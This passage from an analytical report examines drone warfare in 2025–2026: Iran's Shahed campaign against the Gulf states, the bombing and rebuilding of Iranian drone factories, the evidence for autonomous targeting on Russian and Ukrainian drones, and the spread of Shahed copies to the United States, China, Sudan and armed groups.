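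The UN Security Council took a smaller step in November 2025, when it renewed its sanctions on Yemen and told the UN Panel of Experts to report on the "direct or indirect sale, supply or transfer" to Yemen of "dual-use components and precursor chemicals". Britain drafted the resolution, which passed because China and Russia abstained rather than vetoing it.

The new wording calls for reports but does not ban the trade. The Century Foundation values it mainly as an opening for talks, and argues that controls will work only if China, Turkey and the Emirates see them as in their own interest. It is somewhat hopeful because Iranian drones have now hit the Gulf states and China has tightened its rules on hobby drones around major cities. But it also reports that Western officials believe Beijing knows Chinese parts reach Iran, Russia and the Houthis, and tolerates the trade.

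### Iran's drone campaign against the Gulf states

In a twelve-day war in June 2025, Iran launched more than 1,000 drones at Israel, which stopped most of them with American, European and Arab help. After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran aimed many more drones at its Gulf neighbours, which host American bases.

From 1 to 8 March the Emirates alone faced 1,422 drones and 246 missiles, by Kasapoğlu's count. Drones made up 71 per cent of all Iranian strikes in the opening weeks, but Iran varied the mix by country, and 68 per cent of what it fired at Qatar was missiles. Iran began with a wave of 1,206 strikes and then launched 190 to 392 a day. By 1 April it had launched 6,770 drones and missiles across the region, according to CSIS.

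On 1 March drones hit a hangar at a British air base in Cyprus and killed six American soldiers in Kuwait in the deadliest attack of the war for American troops. A military investigation later concluded that commanders had made every effort to prevent casualties, but survivors and bereaved families criticised how the Pentagon had handled the attack, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

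Takshashila lists further drone attacks in Bahrain on the American Fifth Fleet's headquarters, a desalination plant and an oil refinery. On 14 March a strike destroyed at least five American refuelling aircraft at a base in Saudi Arabia, and two days later a fuel depot fire halted flights at Dubai's main airport. Nearly all of these targets were buildings or parked aircraft, which suited a weapon that flies to fixed coordinates.

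It is much less clear how many drones the defenders stopped. Kasapoğlu reports that nearly 170 of more than 2,000 ballistic missiles struck their targets, so about 92 per cent did not, but he gives no equivalent figure for drones. The casualties suggest that defenders stopped most of them. CSIS counts ten civilians killed in the Emirates by more than 2,800 missiles and drones between February and May, though attacks on fuel tanks and data centres can do great damage without killing many people.

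The cost is just as uncertain, but it would have depended heavily on the choice of weapon. If the Emirates stopped 90 per cent of those 1,422 drones with one shot each, Patriot missiles at $3 million apiece would have cost about $3.8 billion, and Ukrainian interceptor drones at $2,300 apiece about $3 million. All 1,422 drones would have cost Iran about $50 million at $35,000 each.

The number of interceptors in stock matters as much as their cost. In the June 2025 war, American forces fired over 150 THAAD interceptors, about a quarter of their supply, and replacing them could take years. THAAD shoots down ballistic missiles and isn't normally needed against drones, but drones use up Patriot interceptors and occupy the crews, which lets Iran save its missiles for more important targets. Gulf states have since begun to adopt Ukrainian methods, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's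 Drone Strategy (Part 2)*.

### Strikes on the factories

By the tenth day, American officials estimated that Iranian drone launches had fallen by 83 per cent. Kasapoğlu warns against reading this as the share of drones destroyed. Launch crews may have been hiding, moving or saving their stock. Shaheds take off from simple rails on pickup trucks, and Iran stores them in many places.

American and Israeli aircraft also attacked production. In *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, Lamson (2026) counts more than 20 drone industry sites among their targets from 2024 to 2026, along with more than 40 ballistic missile industry sites and dozens of supporting plants. The planners chose bottlenecks such as guidance, engines and final assembly. The aircraft also hit universities, as well as factories that made carbon fibre, steel and aluminium.

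In April the Pentagon said its forces had destroyed 800 storage sites for one-way attack drones and every factory that made Shaheds, according to Asia Times. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Iran could no longer build missiles, rockets, launchers or drones.

Reports soon contradicted that claim. In May CNN reported American intelligence assessments that Iran had restarted drone production during the April ceasefire (Cohen and Bertrand, 2026, *Iran Rebuilding Military Industrial Base Faster than Expected, Already Producing Drones*). One official said Iran could fully restore its drone attack capability in as little as six months. The Washington Institute estimated that Iran would need six to twelve months to sustain mass salvos again. In July an Iranian official boasted that Iran had tripled drone production (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran boasts tripled drone production as faction reportedly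 opposes US deal*). In October Western officials told Bloomberg that Iran had kept its missile and drone plants working, but the White House rejected that finding (Ben Ari, 2026, *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes*).

Lamson makes the best case that the bombing worked. He thinks Iran may be assembling hundreds or even thousands of weapons from parts it finished before the war, and that the industry that makes those parts is still badly damaged. The intelligence reports are consistent with this, because assembling weapons from old parts also counts as production. The bombing's effect will be easier to judge once those parts run out, when continued production will depend on imports.

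Estimates of the stock vary widely. Takshashila puts it at about 80,000 Shaheds ready for use, with production of 400 a day. That is hard to reconcile with CSIS's estimate that Iran used up about 60 per cent of its drones. Even if all 6,770 weapons launched by 1 April had been drones, that share would imply a stock of only about 11,300 at the start of the war, of which about 4,500 would remain. Lamson told Bloomberg in November that thousands of Shahed-type weapons could remain, which is consistent with that upper limit. Iran could make only 500 airframes a year in 2022, too few to build such a stock, so it must have expanded its factories greatly before the war.

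Bombing seems to have set back Iran's missile industry for longer than its drone industry. In November, Western intelligence put Iran's output at about 50 ballistic missiles a month, roughly half the prewar rate, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes*. Kasapoğlu expects drone production to recover faster because drone parts are modular and easy to substitute, and many small workshops can make them. Solid-fuel missiles need large specialised mixers and controlled chemicals, which few suppliers sell. Each Iranian drone plant also has two replacement sites, according to leaked documents from Sahara Thunder, the Iranian middleman in the Russian deal.

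### The war in December 2026

A temporary ceasefire took effect on 8 April, but the war has not ended. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counted two major diplomatic efforts by August, both of which only paused the fighting. Iran resumed attacks on its neighbours and on shipping in July, and the United States struck back. On 30 August American forces hit Iranian launchers on an island in the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran fired missiles at American sites in Jordan. In early October Iran struck at least ten ships in a week, while President Trump promised not to attack Iran before the November elections.

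By 3 December the United States was relying mainly on a naval blockade, which had turned back 163 commercial vessels. Iran said more oil tankers had hit mines in the strait. Trump argued that the blockade was working without major force.

The blockade cannot cut Iran off from all its suppliers. CSIS reports that Pakistan authorised re-exports to Iran by land in April. CSIS also expects more trade to cross the Caspian Sea, which only five countries border. Iran sent drone components to Russia over the Caspian in 2022, and Russia may now be sending components back the same way. Iran's attacks on the Emirates did more harm to its best supply route, which ran through them, than any sanction had done. The Emirates then closed their embassy in Tehran and reportedly cancelled Iranians' visas and bombed an Iranian refinery, though they have announced no change in trade policy.

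### Delay, cost and home-made weapons

Hezbollah provides the clearest evidence that cutting a supply route can weaken an armed group. Syrian officials told The Century Foundation that Iran and Hezbollah were still moving arms through Syria until February 2026, but much more slowly than before the Assad government fell in December 2024. The officials belong to the new government and have reason to claim credit for the slowdown, but they admitted that the traffic continued. The Washington Institute reports that since March 2026 Hezbollah has relied heavily on FPV drones guided through fibre-optic cable, which are accurate and hard to jam but have a much shorter range than one-way attack drones. Relying on them would make sense for a group short of long-range weapons, although Israeli troops were also close enough to hit with short-range ones.

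Sanctions probably raise costs as well. Zehri's parts went from Asia to Lebanon through Germany and Spain, and every extra company and journey costs money. But even if the price of a Shahed's MD550 engine doubled, the drone would still cost a small fraction of a Patriot.

The Century Foundation's strongest objection to cutting off weapons supplies is that blockades led groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah to learn to make their own. But the blockade also left Hamas with shorter-range drones than the Iranian ones that reach the Iraqi militias freely. A blockaded group may therefore be less dangerous at first but much harder to disarm later.

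Iran also trained Hamas's and Hezbollah's engineers. Without that training, the same blockades might simply have left both groups with fewer weapons. The Washington Institute proposes targeting expertise as well as the supply of parts, by offering Iranian drone engineers visas, research grants and protection for their families if they defect. This might slow Iran's own work on new models, but it would come too late to stop Hezbollah or the Houthis, who already have trained engineers and now teach others.

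## 2023 to 2026: drones that navigate and find targets without an operator

Export controls did not stop Iran from getting an engine for its drones, and they have not kept small commercial computers out of Russian ones. A drone with a camera and one of these computers can work out its position when satellite signals fail. In a few cases, software also seems to have picked the target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian investigators concluded from the wreckage that no person had chosen the exact point of impact. In December Ukrainian officials and analysts suggested that jet-powered drones attacking Kyiv also used software to detect targets, but they offered much less evidence.

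### Why jamming creates the demand

Jamming can cut off a drone's satellite signal, its link to the operator, or both. Image-based navigation replaces the satellite signal, and terminal guidance replaces the operator's link over the last stretch of flight. A drone with autonomous targeting needs no link, because nobody has to watch its video.

Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at the Washington think tank CSIS, said in its *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025) that the main job of AI on Ukrainian drones was to overcome jamming. She also called AI "really hard" and said that Ukrainian developers had found a simpler answer, a fibre-optic cable that connects the drone to its pilot. Makers claim ranges of 40 or 50 kilometres, though the weight of the cable reduces how much explosive the drone can carry. Cable is therefore a cheap alternative to autonomy at the front. The case for autonomy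 is stronger at long range, because no cable could reach Kyiv from Russia and the alternative is a chain of radio relays.

Long-range attackers have a second motive. Software that recognises targets would let a drone attack a moving train or lorry far behind the front without satellite internet or a radio mesh, according to a 2026 investigation of Russia's autonomous weapons by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, and AIN, a technology news site.

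Defenders can't jam a drone that doesn't rely on radio signals, so they lose their cheapest weapon. They also lose some warning, since many detectors pick up a drone's radio transmissions. Ukraine then has to hit each drone physically, which at the front can cost more than the drone itself.

### What each function needs and how it fails

| Function | Signal it makes up for | What it needs | How it fails |
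|---|---|---|---|
| Image-based navigation | Satellite navigation | Camera, small computer, stored images of the route | The ground does not match the images |
| Terminal guidance | Operator's link, at the end of the flight | Camera, small computer, a person to mark the target | The software loses the marked object or follows something else |
| Autonomous targeting | Operator's link, for the whole flight | Camera, more powerful computer, training images of each type of target | The software misidentifies an object or finds no target |

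Image-based navigation is the oldest of the three. American Tomahawk missiles used it in the 1980s, and Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile uses a version whose electronics weigh about 20 kilograms. Molfar and AIN report that a computer the size of a credit card can now do the same work. Such a computer costs about $100, according to Kryzhanivska's weekly drone summary, which makes the method cheap enough for a drone meant for one flight.

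The method depends on how well the camera's picture matches the stored one. The news digest h.ua lists weather, light, the landscape and the quality of the stored images as weak points. A field under snow, for example, may look nothing like a photograph of it taken in June. A long stretch without a match can leave the drone well off course, because its inertial unit drifts. h.ua reports that Russia is also studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, but that would first require a large survey of the magnetic field.

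Terminal guidance can be very simple. In CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar describes the version on the Molniya, a cheap Russian plywood-and-foam attack drone. The operator locks on to a target, and the software then follows a moving patch of the picture that contrasts with its background. The software does not classify objects as tanks or ambulances, for example, so it cannot detect when it has drifted on to another vehicle.

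Autonomous targeting requires categories, so developers train a recognition program on many pictures of each kind of target, taken from different angles and in different light. In flight, the program estimates the probability that each object belongs to a category, and the drone attacks only if that probability reaches a threshold the developers set. Lowering the threshold makes the drone fly past fewer real targets but strike more wrong objects. To keep such programs up to date, the Russian drone maker Kronshtadt developed a system that retrains them on a unit's own recent footage.

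Molfar and AIN argue that even an error rate of 25 per cent would not matter to an attacker with enough cheap drones. That is plausible for the attacker, but the misdirected drones would still hit something. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, according to CSIS. If all of them had chosen their own targets with that error rate, about 550 would have attacked the wrong target that month.

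The two organisations add that hardware that suggests targets for a person to approve could also be set up to attack them without approval. They see a problem even where a person approves each strike, citing research from the Swedish peace institute SIPRI that found people tend to trust a program's suggestions too readily, especially when the suggestions come fast.

### What each kind of evidence can show

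Recovered hardware is the strongest evidence of autonomy. A drone whose wreck has no antenna or modem almost certainly had no operator in flight, and an unencrypted memory may hold the stored maps and the list of targets the software was trained on. An onboard computer alone is much weaker evidence. Euromaidan Press' *New Russian reconnaissance drone uses British Raspberry Pi microcomputer* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found one in the Molniya-2R, a surveillance drone.

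Video can show that a drone hit something, but not whether a pilot or software chose the target. Officials have access to wrecks and intelligence, but they also want money, missiles and sympathy, which may bias their accounts. Manufacturers' claims are the weakest evidence because calling a drone "autonomous" helps sell it.

News reports often blur the categories further. In July 2026 a Russian missile destroyed the Kyiv factory of Terminal Autonomy, an American-owned company. OECD's *Russian Missile Strike Destroys AI Drone Factory in Kyiv* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the company's drones as having autonomous targeting in one passage and terminal guidance in another. They would be autonomous weapons only if they had autonomous targeting.

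### Russian experiments, 2023 to 2025

Molfar and AIN trace the Russian work to researchers and small companies. In 2022 a scientist at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology described drone cameras that could navigate without GPS, and he later appeared on patents for recognising military vehicles. In 2023 a co-founder of the drone maker Albatros told the Russian Defence Ministry that he was in talks with a software team about a guidance system for FPV drones.

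Terminal guidance was the first autonomous function to reach the front in large numbers. The Molniya drone appeared there in May 2024, at a reported price of about $300. According to CSIS, all the versions now in mass production have basic homing software. *"Molniya" with AI* (2025), by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, describes the homing device as a video tracker "marketed as artificial intelligence". In both accounts, it follows an object that a person has picked.

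The Lancet, a more expensive Russian loitering munition, probably works in much the same way. One operator said he could switch on a feature in the final approach that "takes over and does the job". The Lancet's maker has credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, which might suggest more independence, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's.

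A smaller drone, the V2U, is the first Russian weapon that CSIS thinks was probably fully autonomous in combat. It has a range of 40 to 60 kilometres and a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. Ukrainian technicians found mobile-phone modems in the V2Us they recovered in June and July 2025. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other radio, but had a camera and an Nvidia computer powerful enough to run recognition software. An operator therefore could not have steered them, and a drone that only flew to fixed coordinates would not need such a computer.

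CSIS also describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and then attacked. It treats this as the drones choosing a target as a group, but wrecks from the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected them. CSIS acknowledges that the idea that V2Us recognise one another by wing markings is a guess from images.

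In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that drones still needed an operator to identify the target. The autumn wrecks are the main reason to revise that judgement. They are not conclusive evidence, because the V2U's examiners work for one side in the war, and TechRadar noted in 2026 that no other source had confirmed Ukrainian military intelligence's description of the drone.

### A doubtful case: the Lancet in central Kyiv

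On 16 March 2026 a drone crashed on Kyiv's Independence Square. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express identified it as a Lancet from its X-shaped tail, and RBC-Ukraine's *Russian AI drone reportedly reaches central Kyiv for the first time* (2026) spread the claim that AI had guided it there. The official report on the attack listed no Lancets, according to Kyiv Post. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist and government adviser known as "Flash", also doubted the story, according to an update to Khomenko's *Russian AI-Controlled Lancet Drone Reportedly Reaches Kyiv's City Center*.

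Defense Express itself did not rule out radio control. According to Interfax-Ukraine, it thought the drones might have coordinated through mesh modems or the mobile network, and said that Kyiv, 90 kilometres from Belarus, was within the longest ranges Russia had claimed for the Lancet. The drones' unexpected arrival is therefore weak evidence that they were autonomous, since a better radio could also explain it.

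### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The petrol-station attack is the best-documented case of autonomous targeting in the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the findings of New York Times interviews with Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators. About six Molniya drones flew together in the attack. None had an antenna or transmitted radio signals, but they carried cameras and Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars.

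The computer in the drone that killed the three people was not encrypted, so investigators could read its contents. They found terrain images for navigation, and code that they said showed which kinds of target the software was trained to recognise and attack. The newspaper did not publish photographs of that wreck, but Ukrainian officials showed its reporters two others, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia computer inside each.

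Investigators believe that a person programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that the software then picked something there to hit, such as a propane tank. The reporting does not say which objects the software could attack. If it could consider only the station's own tanks, it chose an aiming point within a target that a person had selected, which is close to terminal guidance. If it would have attacked any tank it recognised along the way, or any vehicle nearby, it was choosing targets itself. The software was trained to recognise a list of target types, which suggests that it could choose more broadly, so the attack probably meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

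Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones around Zaporizhzhia since May. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Ukrainian crews first shot down an autonomous Molniya within days of the July attack, using interceptor drones from the Ukrainian maker General Cherry. General Cherry's interceptors had accounted for 43 per cent of the Molniyas that Ukraine brought down in March, so Ukraine had a way to shoot down the drone before Russia removed its radio.

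Interceptors are an expensive defense. If a basic Molniya costs about $300 and its computer a few hundred dollars more, a typical $2,300 interceptor costs over twice as much as its target. Jamming costs almost nothing per drone once the equipment is in place.

### Stored maps on the Geran

Russia's larger drones took up image-based navigation a few months later. On 27 September 2026 the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta relayed reports from military channels that a new version of the jet-powered Geran-5 had an image-based navigation system called Susanin. (Ivan Susanin is a Russian folk hero who led Polish soldiers astray in a forest.)

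The evidence improved over the next six weeks. In early October the German trade press was still asking whether the report was true (Linnemann, 2026, *Geran-5 K5*). Two days later Beskrestnov said that both the Geran-4 and the Geran-5 had the system (NV, 2026, *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation*) and that it used Google map imagery (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). By November Ukrainian military intelligence had examined one of the new drones and published its specifications. The drone is four metres long, much shorter than the first Geran-5, and carries 90 kilograms for 1,000 kilometres.

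Accounts of how well Susanin works differ. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation*, writes that it keeps the drone accurate under jamming, even in the final approach. Beskrestnov also said that jamming does not affect the system itself, but in December he called it inaccurate and unfinished, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal. Kryzhanivska seems to describe the system's intended performance, while Beskrestnov describes how it performed over Kyiv. Susanin works better by day than at night, according to Lrytas' *Atnaujinti rusų „Geran-5“ turi vieną reikšmingą patobulinimą* (2026), a Lithuanian report.

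Nothing in these reports shows that a Geran with Susanin chooses its target. A planner picks the destination before launch, as with the original Shahed-136. The change still matters to Ukraine, which relies on jamming to stop many Gerans. Beskrestnov expects Russia to put optical navigation on large numbers of cheap cruise missiles in 2027.

### The daytime strikes on Kyiv, December 2026

On 2 December Russia launched 35 jet-powered drones during the day, almost all at Kyiv. Most were apparently Geran-5s. City authorities and EU officials counted ten dead and more than 50 injured, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026), while President Zelensky said eight had died. The attack also damaged the German embassy. An attack the day before had killed five people. On 3 December a drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in the Obolon district and killed at least four people,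 and another killed one person in a block of flats.

The Financial Times reported that Russia was increasingly using drones with AI target detection against Kyiv to get past Ukrainian jamming, according to a summary on the Ukrainian site vlasti.net. The article quoted Beskrestnov, who said that when a drone is jammed, the standard program keeps it looking for its target "as long as it has fuel", while another program makes it strike wherever it is. According to *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych 2026), he added that electronic warfare could not shoot down or redirect these drones, and that all the missiles that worked against them were imported.

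Neither program has to involve autonomous targeting. A drone that strikes wherever it is does not select a target, although the result is indiscriminate. A drone that keeps looking may have recognition software, or it may only be trying to match the ground to stored images to find its original coordinates. Susanin would produce the second pattern. The Financial Times's account relies on officials and analysts, and the strike reports do not describe a wreck with trained target categories like the one from Zaporizhzhia.

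The places where the drones fell also don't show whether software chose the targets. Falling debris caused much of the harm on 2 December, including two deaths in the Holosiivskyi district and the car fires in the centre. A jammed drone with a poor position estimate could also hit a random building.

Some analysts think Russia attacked by day to train its systems. Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, counted 60 to 65 jet drones sent at Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. He argues that Russia was using the city to calibrate optical guidance and learning from videos that residents posted. Daylight would help a camera, but Russia was already sending jet drones at Kyiv around the clock in August, a month before the first reports of Susanin on the Geran-5, so it had other reasons for daytime raids.

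Rob Lee, a military analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, thinks Russia has become more willing to take risks. Until early September, he said, Russia rarely struck the government and diplomatic quarter by day because it might kill foreign diplomats. Russia does not need new software to frighten civilians and their allies, so testing may well have been a useful by-product of a campaign it would have run anyway.

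Most likely, people chose the targets before launch, and optical navigation, which was still unreliable, guided some of the drones. A recovered computer with a list of target types would change that judgement.

### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine has also tested weapons that choose their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukrainian forces were trying them out in Russian-occupied Crimea. No deaths from those attacks had been reported by August, according to Meduza's summary. Fedorov's admission is fairly credible because Ukraine was condemning Russia for the same practice, but it does not show how many drones were involved or what they hit.

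Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade use Bumblebee drones from Swift Beat, a company belonging to former Google head Eric Schmidt. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, they said in March 2026 that the software can pick out a particular target from a database, lock on to it and guide the drone in, with or without a pilot. With a pilot, this is advanced terminal guidance, but without one the Bumblebee would be an autonomous weapon if nobody marks the target beforehand. The soldiers have used the drone, so their account is more credible than marketing material, but it doesn't make clear whether someone marks the target.

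Most Ukrainian work on drone autonomy concerns the last stretch of flight. WhoWhatWhy watched engineers from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, send a drone at a Lada driving along a test road near Kyiv. An operator launched the drone, and people followed it on a screen. In September 2026 the Defence Ministry and Brave1, the state's defence-technology agency, tested guidance modules from seven makers against moving ground targets. Six passed and were recommended for purchase, according to the Ukrainian news site Holovne v Ukraini. The trial was of modules for the final approach, although the site's headline described the drones as finding their targets themselves.

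Drones that pass a trial may still miss their targets in combat. The best combat figures are still the success rates of up to 80 per cent that CSIS reported in 2025 for drones whose targets a person had chosen. These rates measure how well the drones steer to a target, so they don't show how often software would identify the right one.

Ukraine has a different reason to want autonomy in its interceptors. Few can catch a jet-powered Geran from behind. An interceptor can be slower if it meets the Geran head-on, but it then has almost no time to aim. If an interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour meets a Geran-5 flying at 600, they close at 250 metres a second and cover the last 500 metres in two seconds.

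On 8 December 2026 Ukraine's Defence Ministry announced that an AI-guided interceptor had destroyed a Geran-5 this way, using a system from the American-Ukrainian company Perennial Autonomy. The company supplied a 19-second video, but the announcement did not include a date, place, unit or model, according to the Kyiv Independent. The video and the ministry's statement support the claim of one interception but do not include a success rate. Brave1 says two developers are working on head-on interception and seven on final guidance against targets faster than 400 kilometres an hour.

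It is also unclear whether a person picked out the Geran before the software took over. This matters less here than in Zaporizhzhia, because a jet drone approaching at 500 kilometres an hour is hard to confuse with a civilian object. Armies may face the least opposition to letting software choose targets when they use it for air defence.

### Who or what chose the target

| Case | Best evidence | Who or what chose the target |
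|---|---|---|
| Molniya with a video tracker, 2024–25 | Studies of its components | The operator |
| V2U, from October 2025 | Recovered hardware with no radio | Probably software |
| Drone on Independence Square, March 2026 | Fragments of disputed type | Unknown |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Recovered hardware and code | Software, at a place a person had chosen |
| Geran-4 and Geran-5 with Susanin | Recovered hardware | A person, before launch |
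| Jet drones over Kyiv, December 2026 | Statements by officials and analysts | Probably a person, before launch |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea | Statement by a former minister | Software, by his account |
| Bumblebee (Ukraine) | Statements by soldiers who use it | The pilot, or possibly software when flown without one |
| Head-on interceptor (Ukraine) | Maker's video and ministry statement | Unknown |

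Only two Russian cases include recovered hardware that points to software choosing the target. Both involve small drones with a range of tens of kilometres, not descendants of the Shahed. This fits how the functions fail, since a small drone near the front can search a short stretch of ground that its developers have recent pictures of, whereas a Geran would have to recognise its target after flying hundreds of kilometres over places that may have changed.

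Later cases may be harder to judge. According to Beskrestnov, the autonomous Molniya that Ukraine intercepted in July carried a device meant to destroy the drone if anyone opened it. The computer from the petrol-station attack was readable only because it was not encrypted, and Russia could easily encrypt future ones. Investigators would then have to infer how a drone worked from a wreck with a camera, a computer and no antenna.

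## 2024 to 2026: copies, new users and the evidence of autonomous targeting among them

By late 2026 the United States had copied the Shahed-136 and used the copy against Iran, a Chinese company was advertising a similar drone at a lower price, and both sides in Sudan's civil war apparently had one-way attack drones. There is far less evidence that targeting software has spread. Outside Russia and Ukraine, the best-known claim that a drone chose its own target comes from Libya in 2020 and remains unproven.

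### The American copy

The American copy is called LUCAS, short for Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System. The US military confirmed its first combat use on 28 February 2026, the day the war with Iran began, according to *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026). Ukrainian forces had recovered their first Shahed-136 wreck about three and a half years earlier. The United States first had to decide that it wanted a weapon it expected to lose in large numbers. Technical ability probably had little to do with the delay, since the country has built far more complex cruise missiles for decades.

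LUCAS costs $35,000 to $40,000, according to *Analysis Of Shahed Drones From Ukraine To The Middle East*, so it is no cheaper than the Iranian original. Its main improvement is reportedly a satellite connection to command centres, and it can also carry sensors or radio relays in place of explosives. A defence-news website is the source for these features, which are less certain than the drone's use in combat.

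The satellite connection matters because the US Army wants to use such drones against enemy warships, as Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries*. At a Shahed's speed, a drone needs almost three hours to fly 500 kilometres. A warship travelling at 55 kilometres an hour could move 150 kilometres in that time, so either someone has to send the drone new coordinates or the drone has to find the ship itself. An army with its own satellites can send new coordinates, which leaves the choice of target with a person.

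American production is still developing. In November Machina received a $9 million contract to show that its robotic system can build LUCAS drones at remote sites, in factories that fit inside containers (Altman 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*). The contract is worth about as much as 240 drones, so it is a trial.

In August 2026 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced a multinational attack-drone unit called Task Force Falcon Strike. Americans and personnel from regional partners will operate it together, according to Radio Svoboda's *CENTCOM США оголосив про створення «першої в історії» багатонаціональної групи ударних дронів*. The partners may not own the drones, but they will gain operating experience, which Iran's allies kept even when they lost their supply of weapons.

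### A $10,000 Chinese version

Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms company, has developed the Feilong-300D, a delta-winged drone with a petrol engine, reportedly modelled on the Shahed-136. Al Jundi's *China Stuns Market with $10,000 Long-Range Attack Drone* gives a price of about $10,000 and a range of roughly 1,000 kilometres. The range comes from Norinco's own simulations. The price is also doubtful, because the German engine that Iran copied costs more than that alone. Norinco may have a much cheaper engine, or the price may exclude the warhead or apply only to very large orders.

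If the Feilong's price is real, a defender could fire only four $2,300 interceptor drones at each one before spending more than the attacker, compared with fifteen at each $35,000 Geran.

Norinco intends to sell the FL-300D abroad as well as to the Chinese military, according to Army Recognition's *China's $10K Truck-Launched FL-300D Drone to Overwhelm Air Defenses*. The outlet's *UAE studies China's Feilong-300D loitering munition as a low-cost long-range strike option* describes unofficial Emirati interest but no sale. According to the same report, the Emirates now exports drones itself, and Emirati-built systems are appearing in African and Middle Eastern wars. A sale to the Emirates could therefore lead to further transfers.

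### What Iran sold to Venezuela, Sudan and Tajikistan

The Century Foundation reports that Iran has sold finished drones and manufacturing blueprints to Venezuela and Sudan as well as Russia. These sales do not establish that Venezuela or Sudan has Shaheds, because the aircraft documented there are mostly Mohajers, which return to base.

Venezuela has assembled Iranian drones since the mid-2000s, according to the Takshashila Institution. It makes the Mohajer-2 under the name ANSU-100 and has the newer Mohajer-6. Iran flew Mohajer-6s to Sudan's army around 2024, when the army was short of weapons. Iran also opened a factory in Tajikistan in 2022 to make the Ababil-2, a family that includes surveillance and one-way attack versions, but Takshashila does not specify which the factory makes.

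Governments with airfields and trained crews can operate reusable aircraft, which are more useful to them than one-way drones. The one-way models went mainly to armed groups and to Russia, which wanted to fire them in large numbers.

### Russian-made drones in Iranian hands

In early March 2026, after Iranian attacks on the Emirates, a drone marked Geran-2 turned up at an Emirati port. In *Iran Launches Russian Geran Drones*, an article for a Ukrainian outlet, Kabachynskyi reports that the drone carried the letters of the Kupol factory in Izhevsk and a serial number that suggests production around 2024. He thinks Moscow probably sent Iran a shipment, but says the drone's route remains unclear.

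The markings are good evidence that Russia made this drone but weak evidence that it regularly supplies Iran, because it could have sent a few examples to show what it had changed. Several more wrecks with recent serial numbers would be much stronger evidence of regular supply.

In September the Financial Times reported that Iran had asked Russia that year for advanced Gerans, including jet-powered ones. The newspaper cited Western security officials and a person close to the Kremlin, according to Ynet's *Iran seeks Russia's jet-powered upgrade of its Shahed drones* (2026). These sources did not report a delivery. If they were right, Iran wants to import drones developed from its own Shahed.

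Kabachynskyi makes two further claims that need more support. One is that the Taliban used a Shahed-101, supplied by Iran or Russia, against Pakistan. The other is that the drone that hit the British base in Cyprus on 1 March came from Lebanon, which would make Hezbollah a Shahed user. The base is a short flight from Lebanon, but it is also about 1,700 kilometres from western Iran, within most estimates of the Shahed-136's range. The Century Foundation found that Hezbollah, the Houthis and Iraqi groups had reportedly used the Shahed-131 or Shahed-136, but that none of these reports was definitive.

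### Al-Shabaab: training without drones so far

The Houthis' contacts with al-Shabaab, the Somali group affiliated with al-Qaeda, became public after security forces in the Yemeni port of Mukalla detained Ahmed Elmi Samatar in September 2024. Samatar, a Somali, confessed to belonging to the group. He had arranged for its fighters to travel to Yemen and for Houthi operatives to look for missile and drone launch sites in Somalia. Confessions in custody are not always reliable, but other evidence supports parts of this one.

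A UN report described two meetings in Somalia, in July and September 2024, at which the Houthis agreed to provide al-Shabaab with weapons and technical help. In return, it would increase piracy and collect ransoms, according to The National's *Money, spies and Hezbollah* (2026). Al-Shabaab mainly wanted anti-aircraft weapons and drones to deter American air strikes.

South24, a Yemeni news and research outlet, reported that a UN panel had found that fighters had learned to make drones and bombs in Houthi territory, and that two Houthi engineers had gone to the Somali town of Jilib to teach drone modification. Officials told the panel that about 400 Somalis had travelled to Yemen for training. In September 2026 Somali media reported that Al-Shabaab fighters had spent three months in Saada, the Houthis' home province, learning to assemble and fly drones (allAfrica's *Al-Shabaab Fighters Spent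 3 Months in Yemen Learning Drone Assembly, Control Systems* (2026)). That report relies on unnamed local and security sources.

Matthew Bryden, a former UN official in Somalia, says Houthi trainers regularly visit three Somali regions and the Houthis also deal with the Somali branch of Islamic State and with clan militias (ADF Magazine, *Houthi Technology Transfer Fuels Violence in Somalia*, 2026).

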